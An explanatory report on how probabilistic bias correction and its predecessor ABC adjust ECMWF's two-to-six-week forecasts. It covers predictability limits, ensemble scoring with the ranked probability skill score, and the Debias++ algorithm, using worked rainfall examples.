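# How probabilistic bias correction learns to fix ECMWF subseasonal forecast errors

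## Forecasts beyond two weeks and how they are scored

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method for improving weather forecasts that look two to six weeks ahead. Instead of simulating the atmosphere, it compares another model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, then adjusts the probabilities in that model's new forecast to offset recurring errors. Its developers work at MIT, Microsoft, Harvard, the University of Toronto, the Brazilian mathematics institute IMPA, Rhiza Research and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark at this range. They published the method in *Nature* in October 2026, according to Winn's MIT News article, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (2026). *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues,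 2026) details the algorithms and tests.

Meteorologists call forecasts for this range subseasonal. Farmers, reservoir managers and energy companies can use them because many of their decisions need more than a few days' notice. Winn gives the example of February 2021 in Texas, where three winter storms knocked out much of the energy supply and at least 246 people died; with a longer warning, officials could have moved truckloads of natural gas into the affected areas. A subseasonal forecast predicts the average over a week rather than conditions on a particular day, because day-to-day swings are large compared with the little that is predictable so far ahead. The tests of PBC use week 3 (days 19 to 25 after the forecast goes out) and week 4 (days 26 to 32).

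### Why a single forecast fails after about two weeks

A dynamical model computes future weather from the physics of the atmosphere and ocean. It starts from an estimate of their current state, which is always slightly wrong because instruments are imperfect and don't measure everywhere. The atmosphere is chaotic, so this small error grows until the forecast is no more like the real weather than a random day from the same season would be.

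Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from their finding that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist usually associated with the limit, supplied the deeper argument in 1969. He argued that errors grow fastest at the smallest scales, those of individual clouds and gusts, and then spread upward into larger weather systems. Smaller initial errors therefore grow faster, so each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by less time than the one before, and the gains add up to a finite total. If errors always doubled every five days, each halving would add another five days, without limit. The finite limit Lorenz described is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.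 *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in physics-based models, where the tiniest initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

Later estimates have moved the limit only a little. One study cited by Vonich and Hakim found that cutting today's initial error tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Experiments with models fine enough to represent storm clouds indicate that errors stop growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

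AI weather models have reopened the question. They learn from past weather how one atmospheric state follows another, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that they lack the butterfly effect. Very small initial differences grow slowly, and at the same rate however small they are. The team attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast motions, so a network can learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average without learning their rapid error growth. As evidence, they ran the published versions of one AI model, Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With the shortest step, errors grew much more as they do in a physical model, and the useful range of the forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

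Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with another AI model, GraphCast. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, measured the errors against what happened, and traced those errors back through the network to find small changes in the starting state that would have reduced them. Repeating this many times cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and in a subset of 61 cases some skill lasted to 33 days. But the procedure requires knowing the outcome, so it cannot make a forecast, and nobody has shown how to find such starting states in advance. When they put the same states into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at most, which suggests that much of the adjustment compensated for faults specific to GraphCast. The theory may well need revision, but a single model run still gives forecasters very little useful information about week 3.

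This limit would apply even to a perfect model. Real models also accumulate errors of their own, because they reach week 3 by many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, and a slight fault in the physics affects every step. If a model cools some region by 0.02 °C too much each day and the fault adds up, the region is half a degree too cold by day 25, in every run and every year. Guan and colleagues describe this compounding as a core difficulty of subseasonal forecasting, and note that it is worst for rain, which depends on many parts of a model and varies sharply from place to place. ECMWF's own AI model for this range, AIFS-SUBS, takes 24-hour steps instead of the six-hour steps of its parent model, partly to limit the build-up of error (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

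Drift from faulty physics has much the same sign in each forecast, so forecasters can identify it from a long enough record of past forecasts and remove it with a correction. They can't use that record to predict the sign of chaotic error, which varies from run to run.

### What remains predictable

Some parts of the climate system change slowly or regularly enough to have a faint effect on the weather three or four weeks later. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a news article on the model's experimental launch, describes how most of the information in a forecast's starting state has gone after about two weeks, while the influence of the ocean and land surface, which helps seasonal forecasts, is still weak. Forecasters call this gap between two sources of skill the "predictability desert".

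The most important source of skill in the tropics is the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO), a vast region of heavy cloud and rain that travels slowly eastward from the Indian Ocean into the Pacific. Roberts and Vitart (2024) explain in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* that the heat released by its clouds sets off planet-sized waves in the upper winds, which shift weather patterns far outside the tropics. A model that correctly predicts the MJO's position three weeks ahead therefore has some basis for forecasting the weather in places such as North America. *The role of the oceans for subseasonal prediction* (2026) reports that letting a model's ocean and atmosphere influence each other clearly improved its MJO forecasts from about day seven onward. MJO forecasts still contain errors. In one example shown by ECMWF, a forecast that began on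 19 January 2010, the MJO faded too quickly in the dynamical model.

In winter, the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, is another source of predictability. Strong westerly winds circle the Arctic there, and occasionally they break down in a sudden stratospheric warming. The disturbance can spread downward and alter the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic, and with it Europe's weather, for weeks. Sea surface temperature and soil moisture also have a slower influence.

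These sources of predictability are not always present. Sudden warmings and strong MJO episodes occur only a few times a year and affect some regions more than others. Schloer and colleagues point out that a learning method therefore has few examples to learn from, and that a single year is too short to test a subseasonal model properly. They held back five years for testing.

### From an ensemble to five probabilities

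A single model run cannot describe the weather in week 3, so forecasting centers use an ensemble, a set of runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions. The share of these runs, called members, that produce an outcome gives its probability. If 30 of 100 members produce heavy rain, the forecast chance of heavy rain is 30%. ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble had 51 members until June 2023 and has had 101 since.

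The centers also run today's model for past dates. These runs, called hindcasts, let researchers compare the model with the weather that followed. ECMWF makes 11-member hindcasts for the same calendar date in each of the previous 20 years. Guan and colleagues use ERA5 as their record of past weather, which ECMWF reconstructs on a grid from a wide range of observations. They forecast temperature and rain over land, and air pressure at sea level over the whole globe, on a grid with cells of 1.5 degrees, about 165 km on a side at the equator.

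The standard baseline a forecast has to beat is climatology, which gives every outcome its long-run frequency for the time of year. To construct it, the team took five weekly values from each of the 20 years before the forecast, one for the target date and the others for the dates two and four days to either side. Four quintile thresholds divide the resulting 100 values for each cell into five equally frequent bins, and climatology gives each bin a 20% chance. The thresholds depend on place and season, so 20 mm of precipitation in a week may count as wet in one cell and dry in another.

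PBC works with cumulative probabilities, where *F*(*k*) is the forecast chance of a value below threshold *k*. For raw ensemble output, *F*(*k*) is the share of members below that threshold. For climatology, the values of *F*(*k*) are always 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

From here on, this report uses an example with invented numbers for one week's rain in one grid cell. The observed thresholds are 5, 12, 20 and 34 mm. Of 100 ensemble members, 10 have less than 5 mm, 24 less than 12 mm, 43 less than 20 mm and 68 less than 34 mm, so the cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.24, 0.43 and 0.68. The ensemble forecast is wetter than climatology, with a 32% chance of more than 34 mm compared with a long-run frequency of 20%.

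### The ranked probability skill score

When the week is over, the observation takes the same form as the forecast. Let *O*(*k*) be 1 if the rain fell below threshold *k* and 0 if it did not. The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up the squared gaps:

RPS = [*F*(1) − *O*(1)]² + [*F*(2) − *O*(2)]² + [*F*(3) − *O*(3)]² + [*F*(4) − *O*(4)]²

The formal definition has a fifth term for the top of the scale, but it is always zero because both the forecast and the observation equal 1 there. A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

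Suppose 27 mm falls, which lies in the fourth bin. The observation is then 0, 0, 0, 1, and the ensemble's score is 0.10² + 0.24² + 0.43² + 0.32² = 0.355. Climatology scores 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.60, so the ensemble did better. If only 9 mm falls, in the second bin, the observation is 0, 1, 1, 1. The ensemble's score rises to 1.015 while climatology's is again 0.60. All five possible results look like this:

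| Rain in the week | RPS of the ensemble | RPS of climatology |
|---|---|---|
| under 5 mm | 1.815 | 1.20 |
| 5 to 12 mm | 1.015 | 0.60 |
| 12 to 20 mm | 0.495 | 0.40 |
| 20 to 34 mm | 0.355 | 0.60 |
| over 34 mm | 0.715 | 1.20 |

Scoring with cumulative probabilities penalizes large misses more than near ones. A forecast of a wet week gets a worse score if the week is dry than if rainfall is average. A score based only on the probability given to the bin that occurred would not reflect this difference.

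One week proves nothing about a probability. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) therefore pools many weeks and many cells before comparing the forecast with climatology:

RPSS = 1 − (sum of the forecast's RPS) / (sum of climatology's RPS)

Both sums cover all test dates and grid cells, with each cell weighted by its area because cells on a latitude-longitude grid shrink toward the poles. The rain score excludes cells so dry that even the fourth threshold is zero. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 equals climatology, and a negative score is worse than climatology. The rules for ECMWF's public forecasting competition, *Evaluation System*, use the same pooled score because ECMWF considers an average of weekly ratios less meaningful.

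Skill at this range is small, as the rain example shows. If the ensemble's probabilities are exactly right, the five bins have true chances of 10, 14, 19, 25 and 32%. Weighting the rows of the table by those chances gives an expected score of 0.735 for the ensemble and 0.814 for climatology, a skill of about 0.10. A forecast that correctly raises the chance of a very wet week from 20% to 32% is therefore only about a tenth of the way from climatology to a perfect score.

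### Splitting the error into bias, variance and covariance

The RPS is a sum of squared errors at single thresholds. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, use this to carry results for one threshold over to the whole score, and the same route shows what a correction can do. (The squared error at one threshold is the Brier score, and the skill score built on it returns with extreme weather.)

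Fix a threshold and consider a long series of weeks. Let *F* be the forecast probability and *O* the outcome, 0 or 1. Their long-run averages are *m*F and *m*O, and the bias is *b* = *m*F − *m*O. The error in any week is then

*F* − *O* = (*F* − *m*F) − (*O* − *m*O) + *b*

Square this and average over all weeks. The deviations in brackets average to zero, so their products with the constant *b* disappear, and what remains is

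expected squared error = variance of *O* + variance of *F* − 2 × covariance of *F* and *O* + *b*²

Statisticians name this split after J. Frank Yates. The variance of the outcome depends on the weather, so no forecaster can change it. It equals the error of climatology, which never varies and has no bias as long as the long-run frequencies hold. The variance of the forecast adds to the error, so moving the probability up and down helps only if the movements match what happens. The covariance measures how well they match, and it is the only term that can bring the error below climatology's, since any bias also adds to the error.

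Dividing by the variance of the outcome turns the error into a skill. Let *r* be the correlation between forecast and outcome, and *s* the standard deviation of the forecast divided by that of the outcome. A line of algebra gives

skill = *r*² − (*r* − *s*)² − (*b* / standard deviation of *O*)²

The documentation of climpred, a software library for checking climate forecasts, lists the same formula under the name of the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The formula's middle term penalizes swings of the wrong size. If the forecast varies as much as the outcome and has no bias, then *s* = 1 and the skill is 2*r* − 1, which is positive only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* gives the same threshold for forecasts of single values. At week 3, correlations are usually well below 0.5, so a good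 forecast has to keep its probabilities close to climatology most of the time.

A linear correction replaces every forecast *F* with α + β*F*, where α and β are chosen to minimize the error. The constant α can always bring the bias to zero. The factor β stretches or shrinks the forecast's swings, and the middle term vanishes at β = *r*/*s*. This rescaling doesn't change the strength of the correlation, so the best attainable skill is *r*². In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein therefore treat the squared correlation as a measure of potential skill, which a forecast may or may not realize. After the best rescaling, a skill of 0.10 means a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32, and a skill of 0.04 means a correlation of 0.20.

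In another cell, again with invented numbers, the weather stays below some threshold in 60% of weeks, so the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49. The forecasts average 0.50, have a standard deviation of 0.25, and have a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes. Potential skill is 0.10, but two common errors lower it to about 0.025. Excessive variation in the forecasts reduces it by 0.036, and bias reduces it by 0.042. Removing the bias alone raises the skill to 0.066. Shrinking the variation as well, with a β of 0.63, recovers the full 0.10. A forecast of 0.80 then becomes 0.79, and one of 0.20 becomes 0.41.

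By contrast, a forecast with no signal has zero correlation, so only the formula's two penalties remain, and its skill is negative unless it never departs from climatology. Ferro and colleagues consider an ensemble of *m* members that each draw at random from climatology. The share of members below a threshold varies by chance, which adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* to the expected squared error, where *p* is the long-run frequency. Climatology's own error is *p*(1 − *p*), so the ensemble's skill is −1/*m*, or −0.10 with ten members and −0.01 with a hundred. Real ensembles can score far lower because their members share the faults of one model and can all err in the same direction. This helps explain why, as Guan and colleagues observe, elaborate models routinely do worse at these lead times than a table of long-run averages, especially outside the tropics.

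A correction can therefore remove bias and bring the forecast's swings to the right size. It cannot recover information that the ensemble never had, so the best it can do for a forecast with no signal is flatten the probabilities to climatology, which raises the skill to zero. To raise the skill above *r*², a correction must do more than a single rescaling. It must treat different places, seasons or situations differently, or use other information that bears on the outcome, such as the weather of the past few weeks.

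A correction should enlarge a forecast's swings when the model's predictable signal is too weak compared with its noise. Roberts and Vitart found this fault in ECMWF hindcasts of the North Atlantic pressure pattern for 2001 to 2020. In winter averages over days 16 to 45, the real atmosphere looked more predictable than the model's version of it. Daily values from a much larger set of hindcasts, reaching back to 1959, did not show the fault, and they attributed part of the effect to the small number of cases. Small samples can also mislead a correction, because it estimates α and β from a limited past, and coefficients fitted to chance features of those years will add error to later forecasts.

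The derivation also assumed that climatology has the right frequencies. In a warming climate, these are slightly off because fewer weeks now fall into what was the coldest fifth of the past 20 years, and more fall into the warmest. Murphy and Epstein include a separate term for this mismatch between the historical averages and those of the test period. For temperature in particular, a forecast can gain some skill over climatology just by reflecting the trend, without predicting anything specific to the week in question.

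## Two earlier ways of correcting the forecasts

ECMWF's routine correction removes most of the bias in its subseasonal forecasts but does not adjust how far the forecasts depart from climatology. In 2023, much of the PBC team published a more ambitious method, adaptive bias correction (ABC). ABC uses machine learning but outputs a single value, such as a temperature, instead of a set of probabilities. PBC's developers built on ABC and aimed to outperform ECMWF's correction.

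### ECMWF's routine correction

The correction compares a forecast with the model's own climate instead of the observed one. If the model is usually too wet in some place, a wet forecast there is weaker evidence of unusually wet weather than it seems.

Guan and colleagues reproduce the procedure for their tests and call the result debiased ECMWF. They start from the 11-member hindcasts for the previous 20 years. One calendar date yields 220 values for a grid cell, so they pool nine hindcast dates: the latest on or before the target date, the four before it and the four after it. This gives 11 × 20 × 9 = 1,980 values, all for the same lead time as the forecast. Four model thresholds then divide these values into five bins with the same number of values in each. *F*(*k*) becomes the share of the new forecast's members that fall below model threshold *k*.

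Each lead time has its own thresholds, because a model that drifts toward wetter conditions has a wetter climate in week 4 than in week 3. The ECMWF user guide page *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* explains that comparing forecasts with the model climate builds in some correction for bias and drift. The page gives five hindcast dates and 1,100 values in its text but lists nine dates in its worked example. ECMWF now makes hindcasts every second day, so nine dates span 16 days. Hewson (2025), in *Getting the most out of ECMWF sub-seasonal forecasts*, reports that recent upgrades roughly doubled the frequency of hindcasts. At two hindcast dates a week, nine dates span four weeks, long enough in spring or autumn to mix noticeably different weather.

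In the rain example, suppose the model thresholds are 8, 15, 24 and 38 mm, while the observed ones are 5, 12, 20 and 34 mm. Of the 100 members, 16 have less than 8 mm, 32 less than 15 mm, 52 less than 24 mm and 75 less than 38 mm. The cumulative probabilities rise from 0.10, 0.24, 0.43 and 0.68 to 0.16, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.75. For the five bins, that means:

| Forecast | Driest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Wettest fifth |
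|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Raw ensemble | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |
| After ECMWF's correction | 16% | 16% | 20% | 23% | 25% |

The corrected forecast still favors a wet week, but more than half of the raw forecast's extra chance of a very wet one came from the model's usual wet bias. If 27 mm falls, the corrected forecast has an RPS of 0.461, worse than the raw forecast's 0.355. If 9 mm falls, its RPS is 0.781, better than the raw forecast's 1.015. Over many weeks the gains should outweigh the losses, provided the model does tend to be too wet.

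This removes any constant distortion. If the model adds 4 mm to every weekly total, or exaggerates every total by a fifth, its thresholds shift to match and the count stays the same. By construction, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the hindcasts lie below the four model thresholds, so the average forecast probability matches climatology and the bias *b* in the error formula is close to zero. The method also works for distributions of any shape, which helps with rain because, as Hewson points out, weeks with below-average rain are more common than weeks with above-average rain.

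However, the calculation uses no observations. The hindcasts show what the model usually forecasts, but not whether those forecasts were right. Suppose a model's members all agreed each week on one of the five bins, chosen at random. Over 20 years, each bin would receive a fifth of the hindcasts, so the correction would change nothing. Every cumulative probability would be 0 or 1 and uncorrelated with the weather. In the skill formula, *r* would then be 0 and *s* would be 1, giving a skill of −1.

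Real forecasts can be overconfident, which is a milder version of this fault. Suppose past forecasts for the rain cell departed from climatology twice as far as the results justified. The best correction to 0.16, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.75 would halve each departure, giving 0.18, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.775. The chance of a very wet week would then fall from 25% to 22.5%. Counting members against thresholds cannot make this adjustment.

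Horat and Lerch (2023), in *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales*, found that forecasts corrected this way were overconfident for both temperature and rain. They compared the forecast probabilities with how often each of three bins (below, near and above normal) occurred over two-week periods, using ECMWF forecasts for 2020 from a World Meteorological Organization competition. The RPSS for weeks 3 and 4 together was 0.045 for temperature and −0.004 for rain. A neural network trained on hindcasts for 2000 to 2019 produced flatter, well-calibrated probabilities and raised these scores to 0.064 and 0.024. Its inputs were averages over the ensemble, without the spread of the members, so it must have learned from past errors how much confidence was justified.

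The model does not cause all of this. A small ensemble looks overconfident even if the probabilities behind it are right, because it is partly luck when many members predict an event. Forecasters can check for overconfidence by plotting how often an event occurs against its forecast probability. Reliable forecasts give a line with a slope of 1, and overconfidence lowers the slope. For ECMWF's week-4 temperature forecasts, *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) estimates that the limited number of members would by itself reduce the slope to 0.586 for the warmest third of outcomes and 0.128 for the middle third. The slope falls further for the middle third because its true probability barely changes from week to week, so most of the variation in the number of members predicting it is noise.

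Not all forecasts are overconfident, either. In the 100-member hindcasts of the North Atlantic pressure pattern that Roberts and Vitart examined, the spread of the members generally matched the size of the forecast errors, so flattening every forecast by the same factor would make some of them worse. A factor fitted to 11-member hindcasts also partly offsets the noise of a small sample, so it will flatten a 101-member forecast too much.

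### The benchmark models behind ABC

ABC began with the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a yearlong contest that two federal agencies ran for the western United States. The team's entry, which it describes in *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, combined two fairly elaborate regression methods, one of which selected its predictors from a wide range of measurements and model forecasts. Averaging their forecasts with the bias-corrected forecasts of CFSv2, the US dynamical model, improved that model's skill over 2011 to 2018 by 40 to 50% for temperature and 129 to 169% for rain.

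Simpler methods then turned out to work better. The team presented three of them at a workshop in 2021, in *Learned Benchmarks for Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues). *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2021) presents a public dataset of weather records and model forecasts for the contiguous United States, along with a fuller comparison of methods, tested on the years 2011 to 2020.

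They measured skill by uncentered anomaly correlation, which compares two maps. Let *f* be the forecast in a grid cell, *y* the observation and *c* the 1981 to 2010 average for that date:

skill = sum of (*f* − *c*)(*y* − *c*) / √[sum of (*f* − *c*)² × sum of (*y* − *c*)²]

The sums run over all cells. A score of 1 means that the forecast has the right pattern of departures from average, 0 that the patterns are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. For weeks 3 and 4 together, the average scores were:

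| Method | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| CFSv2 with a standard bias correction | 24.9% | 5.8% |
| Best of seven other learning methods | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Climatology++ | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| CFSv2++ | 32.4% | 16.3% |
| Persistence++ | 32.4% | 13.4% |
| Equal average of the last three | 33.6% | 18.9% |

Informer and N-BEATS, two neural networks for time series, scored below 1% and 9% for temperature. Averaging helped because the three simple methods make partly different errors. PBC also averages two corrections.

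### How ABC works

*Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2023) adapted the three methods to work with any dynamical model, so CFSv2++ became Dynamical++. Adaptive bias correction (ABC) is the equally weighted average of the three adapted methods.

Climatology++ predicts a typical value for the time of year, using observations from past years within ten days of the target calendar date. It does not use the dynamical forecast.

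Dynamical++ first averages forecasts from several recent start dates to reduce noise. It then adds the average past difference between observation and forecast for that place and season. If past forecasts for a grid cell averaged 40 mm over two weeks and the observations averaged 34 mm, it lowers a new forecast of 46 mm to 40 mm. The average difference is taken over a window of up to 35 days on either side of the target date. The name includes "adaptive" because Dynamical++ picks the window and number of start dates that gave the smallest errors over the preceding three years, and Climatology++ chooses its own settings in the same way.

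Persistence++ fits a linear regression in each grid cell:

prediction = β₀ + β₁ × climatology + β₂ × latest observed value + β₃ × an earlier observed value + β₄ × dynamical forecast

The coefficients minimize the squared error over past dates. Unlike the other two methods, Persistence++ can respond to a recent dry spell, and it can give a poor dynamical forecast less weight. PBC includes a new version of Persistence++ that works with probabilities.

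The training data for all three methods come from the SubseasonalClimateUSA collection and include only past temperature, rain and model forecasts. For each test date, the team trained the methods on data available when the forecast was issued. Mouatadid and colleagues tested ABC on 376 grid cells in the contiguous United States for 2018 to 2021, at weeks 3 to 4 and weeks 5 to 6. They measured skill by uncentered anomaly correlation. ABC raised the skill of raw ECMWF temperature forecasts by 60 to 90%, from baselines of 0.18 to 0.25, and the skill of precipitation forecasts by 40 to 69%, from baselines of 0.11 to 0.15.

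ABC also improved on an ECMWF forecast with a standard correction, by 70% for precipitation over a baseline of 0.11. For this correction, Mouatadid and colleagues shifted the ensemble average by the mean difference between observations and hindcasts within six days of the target date. They call this baseline debiased ECMWF too, but it differs from the procedure with model thresholds.

None of these numbers can be compared with an RPSS. Doubling every departure on the forecast map leaves the correlation unchanged, so the measure does not penalize overconfidence. It can also give a positive score to a forecast that contains no information about the weeks being forecast. The average *c* for one calendar date is calculated from only 30 values, so it has a random error. The formula subtracts this error from both forecast and observation, which makes the two maps somewhat alike. For this reason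 alone, a forecast that always gave the true long-run average would score up to 1/√31, or about 0.18, which may explain much of the 15% that Climatology++ scored for precipitation. For temperature, warming since the reference period has a similar effect.

The weakest models gained most from ABC. The temperature skill of CFSv2, for instance, rose by 109 to 289% from baselines of 0.08 to 0.17, and after correction some weak models forecast precipitation about as well as the best dynamical model. Mouatadid and colleagues interpret this as a sign that systematic errors are a main reason why models differ in skill. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because ABC would make the forecasts more alike even if it were not true. Climatology++ produces the same forecast whichever model ABC corrects, and Persistence++ can rely on climatology and recent weather when the model is poor.

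ABC also left most of the dry bias in ECMWF's precipitation forecasts, reducing it from an average of 8.1 mm to 6.2 mm in the test years. The team suggests that rainfall had recently shifted in some regions, which a correction based on earlier years cannot account for.

### Finding the weeks when ABC helps most

Because the sources of predictability come and go, forecasters would like to know in advance when to rely on a correction. To address this, Mouatadid and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among the members of a team. For precipitation in weeks 3 to 4, they divided the credit for ABC's advantage in skill over debiased ECMWF on each date among conditions known when the forecast is issued, such as the phase of the MJO, sea ice, sea surface temperature and pressure patterns at two heights.

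To find how much the MJO contributed to ABC's advantage on one date, the method averages that advantage over past dates that resemble the chosen date in some of the other conditions. It then averages again over only those that also resemble it in MJO phase. It repeats this for every combination of the other conditions, and the average change is the MJO's contribution.

Pressure patterns about 5 km above the ground, the MJO phase, a pattern in the stratosphere and sea ice had the largest influence. The team then counted how many favorable conditions each forecast had. The preprint, *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), gives the resulting skills:

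| Favorable conditions | Share of forecasts | ABC | Debiased ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 20.9% | 15.3% |
| At least 2 | 81% | 22.3% | 13.1% |
| At least 4 | 32% | 24.7% | 8.2% |
| At least 6 | 6% | 29.7% | 10.6% |

The best rule was to use ABC when at least two conditions were favorable and debiased ECMWF otherwise. Between the first row and the row for at least four favorable conditions, ABC's skill rises by about four percentage points while debiased ECMWF's falls by seven, so most of ABC's growing advantage comes from debiased ECMWF doing especially badly in those weeks. The team identified the conditions and calculated these skills from the same four years, so the pattern will probably be weaker on new dates.

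### From single values to probabilities

A reservoir manager who receives a forecast of 40 mm still doesn't know how likely 80 mm is. ABC's developers worked around this by training ABC on the ensemble average, then shifting all 51 ECMWF members twice, once by the amount Dynamical++ had moved the average and once by the amount Persistence++ had. With the single value from Climatology++, this makes 103 values, and the share below a threshold is used as the probability of falling below it. These probabilities scored better than those of the raw ensemble and of two other corrections.

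But moving every member by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, except for rain, where the method resets negative totals to zero. An ensemble that was too narrow therefore stays too narrow, apart from the little width gained by combining two sets with different centers. The workaround also loses most of ABC's pull toward the long-run average, because Climatology++ supplies a third of ABC's single-value forecast but only one of the workaround's 103 values. Mouatadid and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that the ideal would be a correction fitted directly to a probabilistic score.

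Earlier work had already corrected probabilities. *Multimodel Ensembling of Subseasonal Precipitation Forecasts over North America* (2017) used a form of logistic regression to turn the forecasts of three dynamical models, including ECMWF's, into probabilities for three bins. These probabilities were reliable but rarely differed much from climatology. Horat and Lerch's neural networks also produced probabilities directly.

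PBC applies ABC's approach to the cumulative probabilities. It estimates how far *F*(*k*) has differed from the observed frequency at each threshold, rather than how many millimeters to take off a forecast. PBC can therefore fit its corrections to the same squared errors that make up the RPS.

Guan and colleagues say that this lets them adjust the spread and shape of a forecast as well as its center. For the rain forecast of 0.16, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.75, making every member drier can only raise the four numbers or leave them unchanged. PBC can also raise the first two and lower the last two, for example to 0.19, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.72, which widens the forecast by making both very dry and very wet weeks more likely. Or it can change only the last number, for example from 0.75 to 0.78, which cuts the chance of a very wet week from 25% to 22% and moves those 3 percentage points into the next bin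 down.

However, PBC does not produce corrected ensemble members. ABC's workaround produces 102 adjusted versions of the ensemble's rainfall maps, which a hydrologist could feed into a river model, whereas PBC gives only the probabilities at the chosen thresholds. Debias++ replaces ABC's Dynamical++, and the new Persistence++ includes climatology among its inputs, so PBC has no separate successor to ABC's Climatology++.

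## Debias++, which subtracts the average past error

Debias++ is the simpler of PBC's two corrections. At each of the four quintile thresholds, it compares a model's past cumulative probabilities with what happened at the same place and time of year, then subtracts the average difference from the new forecast.

### What the algorithm receives

Debias++ uses the new forecast's *F*(*k*), past values of *F*(*k*) from the same model, and the outcomes *O*(*k*), coded 1 or 0 as in the RPS. The real-time ECMWF forecasts that Guan and colleagues use go back only to 2015, so most of the past values come from hindcasts. Hindcasts are converted to probabilities in the same way as new forecasts. If 3 of a hindcast's 11 members predict less than 12 mm of rain, *F*(2) is 3/11, or 0.27.

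Eleven members give only a rough probability, but this matters less for Debias++ than it would for a correction that rescales the forecast. The share of members below a threshold is higher by chance in some weeks and lower in others, and these deviations largely cancel when averaged. The average error of 11-member hindcasts is therefore a fair estimate of the average error of 101-member forecasts from the same model.

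Debias++ compares all forecasts with observed thresholds, which leaves the model's bias in the probabilities so that the correction can estimate it. Each past week has its own thresholds, taken from the 20 years before it, so a hindcast for June 2006 is compared with thresholds from 1986 to 2005. If warming makes cold weeks rarer, the change does not count as a forecast error as long as the hindcasts show it too.

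The algorithm may learn only from weeks that had ended when the forecast was issued. For a forecast issued on Monday, 1 June 2020, the latest usable outcome is for 25 to 31 May. Week 3 covers days 19 to 25, counting the issue date as day 1, so the target week is 19 to 25 June. The rule matters most when researchers test the method on past years, because the archive also contains the later weather. Training on the week beginning 15 June would reveal part of the outcome being predicted, because that week shares three days with the target week.

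### The calculation for one cell and threshold

Debias++ first chooses whether to include 14, 28 or 35 days on either side of the target date. For 19 June, the shortest window covers weeks that begin between 5 June and 3 July, and the longest covers weeks that begin between 15 May and 24 July. Debias++ uses the window that gave the lowest mean RPS over the previous three years. ABC chose its windows in a similar way, and Mouatadid and colleagues specify that each trial forecast in the comparison used only data available on its issue date.

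The algorithm then gathers the forecasts and outcomes that fall within this window in each of the past 20 years (ABC's Dynamical++ used 12) and calculates

average error(*k*) = average of past *F*(*k*) − average of past *O*(*k*)

corrected *F*(*k*) = new *F*(*k*) − average error(*k*)

Debias++ sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. This can only improve the score, because it moves the forecast closer to both possible outcomes.

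In the rain example, suppose the past 20 years look like this:

| | Under 5 mm | Under 12 mm | Under 20 mm | Under 34 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past forecast | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Share of weeks in which it happened | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average error | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| New forecast | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Corrected forecast | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

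The model has been too wet, so its probabilities of rainfall staying below each threshold were too low. Subtracting the negative average error raises them. The chance of a very wet week falls from 32% to 26%, and the chance of a very dry one rises from 10% to 14%. If 27 mm falls, the corrected forecast's RPS is 0.427, compared with 0.355 for the raw forecast. If 9 mm falls, it is 0.827 instead of 1.015.

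ECMWF's routine correction gave much the same result for this forecast, with a 25% chance of a very wet week. The two methods differ more when the ensemble is nearly unanimous. Suppose all 100 members have more than 40 mm. All four cumulative probabilities are then 0, and they stay at 0 under the routine correction because every member also exceeds the highest model threshold, 38 mm. Debias++ makes the same adjustment as in any other week, giving 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.06. Some doubt about a unanimous forecast for week 3 is probably wise, but Debias++ bases the amount only on the average past error, not on how often such forecasts were wrong.

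The last two of those numbers are also contradictory, since rain cannot be more likely to stay under 20 mm than under 34 mm. This can happen because Debias++ corrects each threshold separately. PBC fixes such contradictions in a later step.

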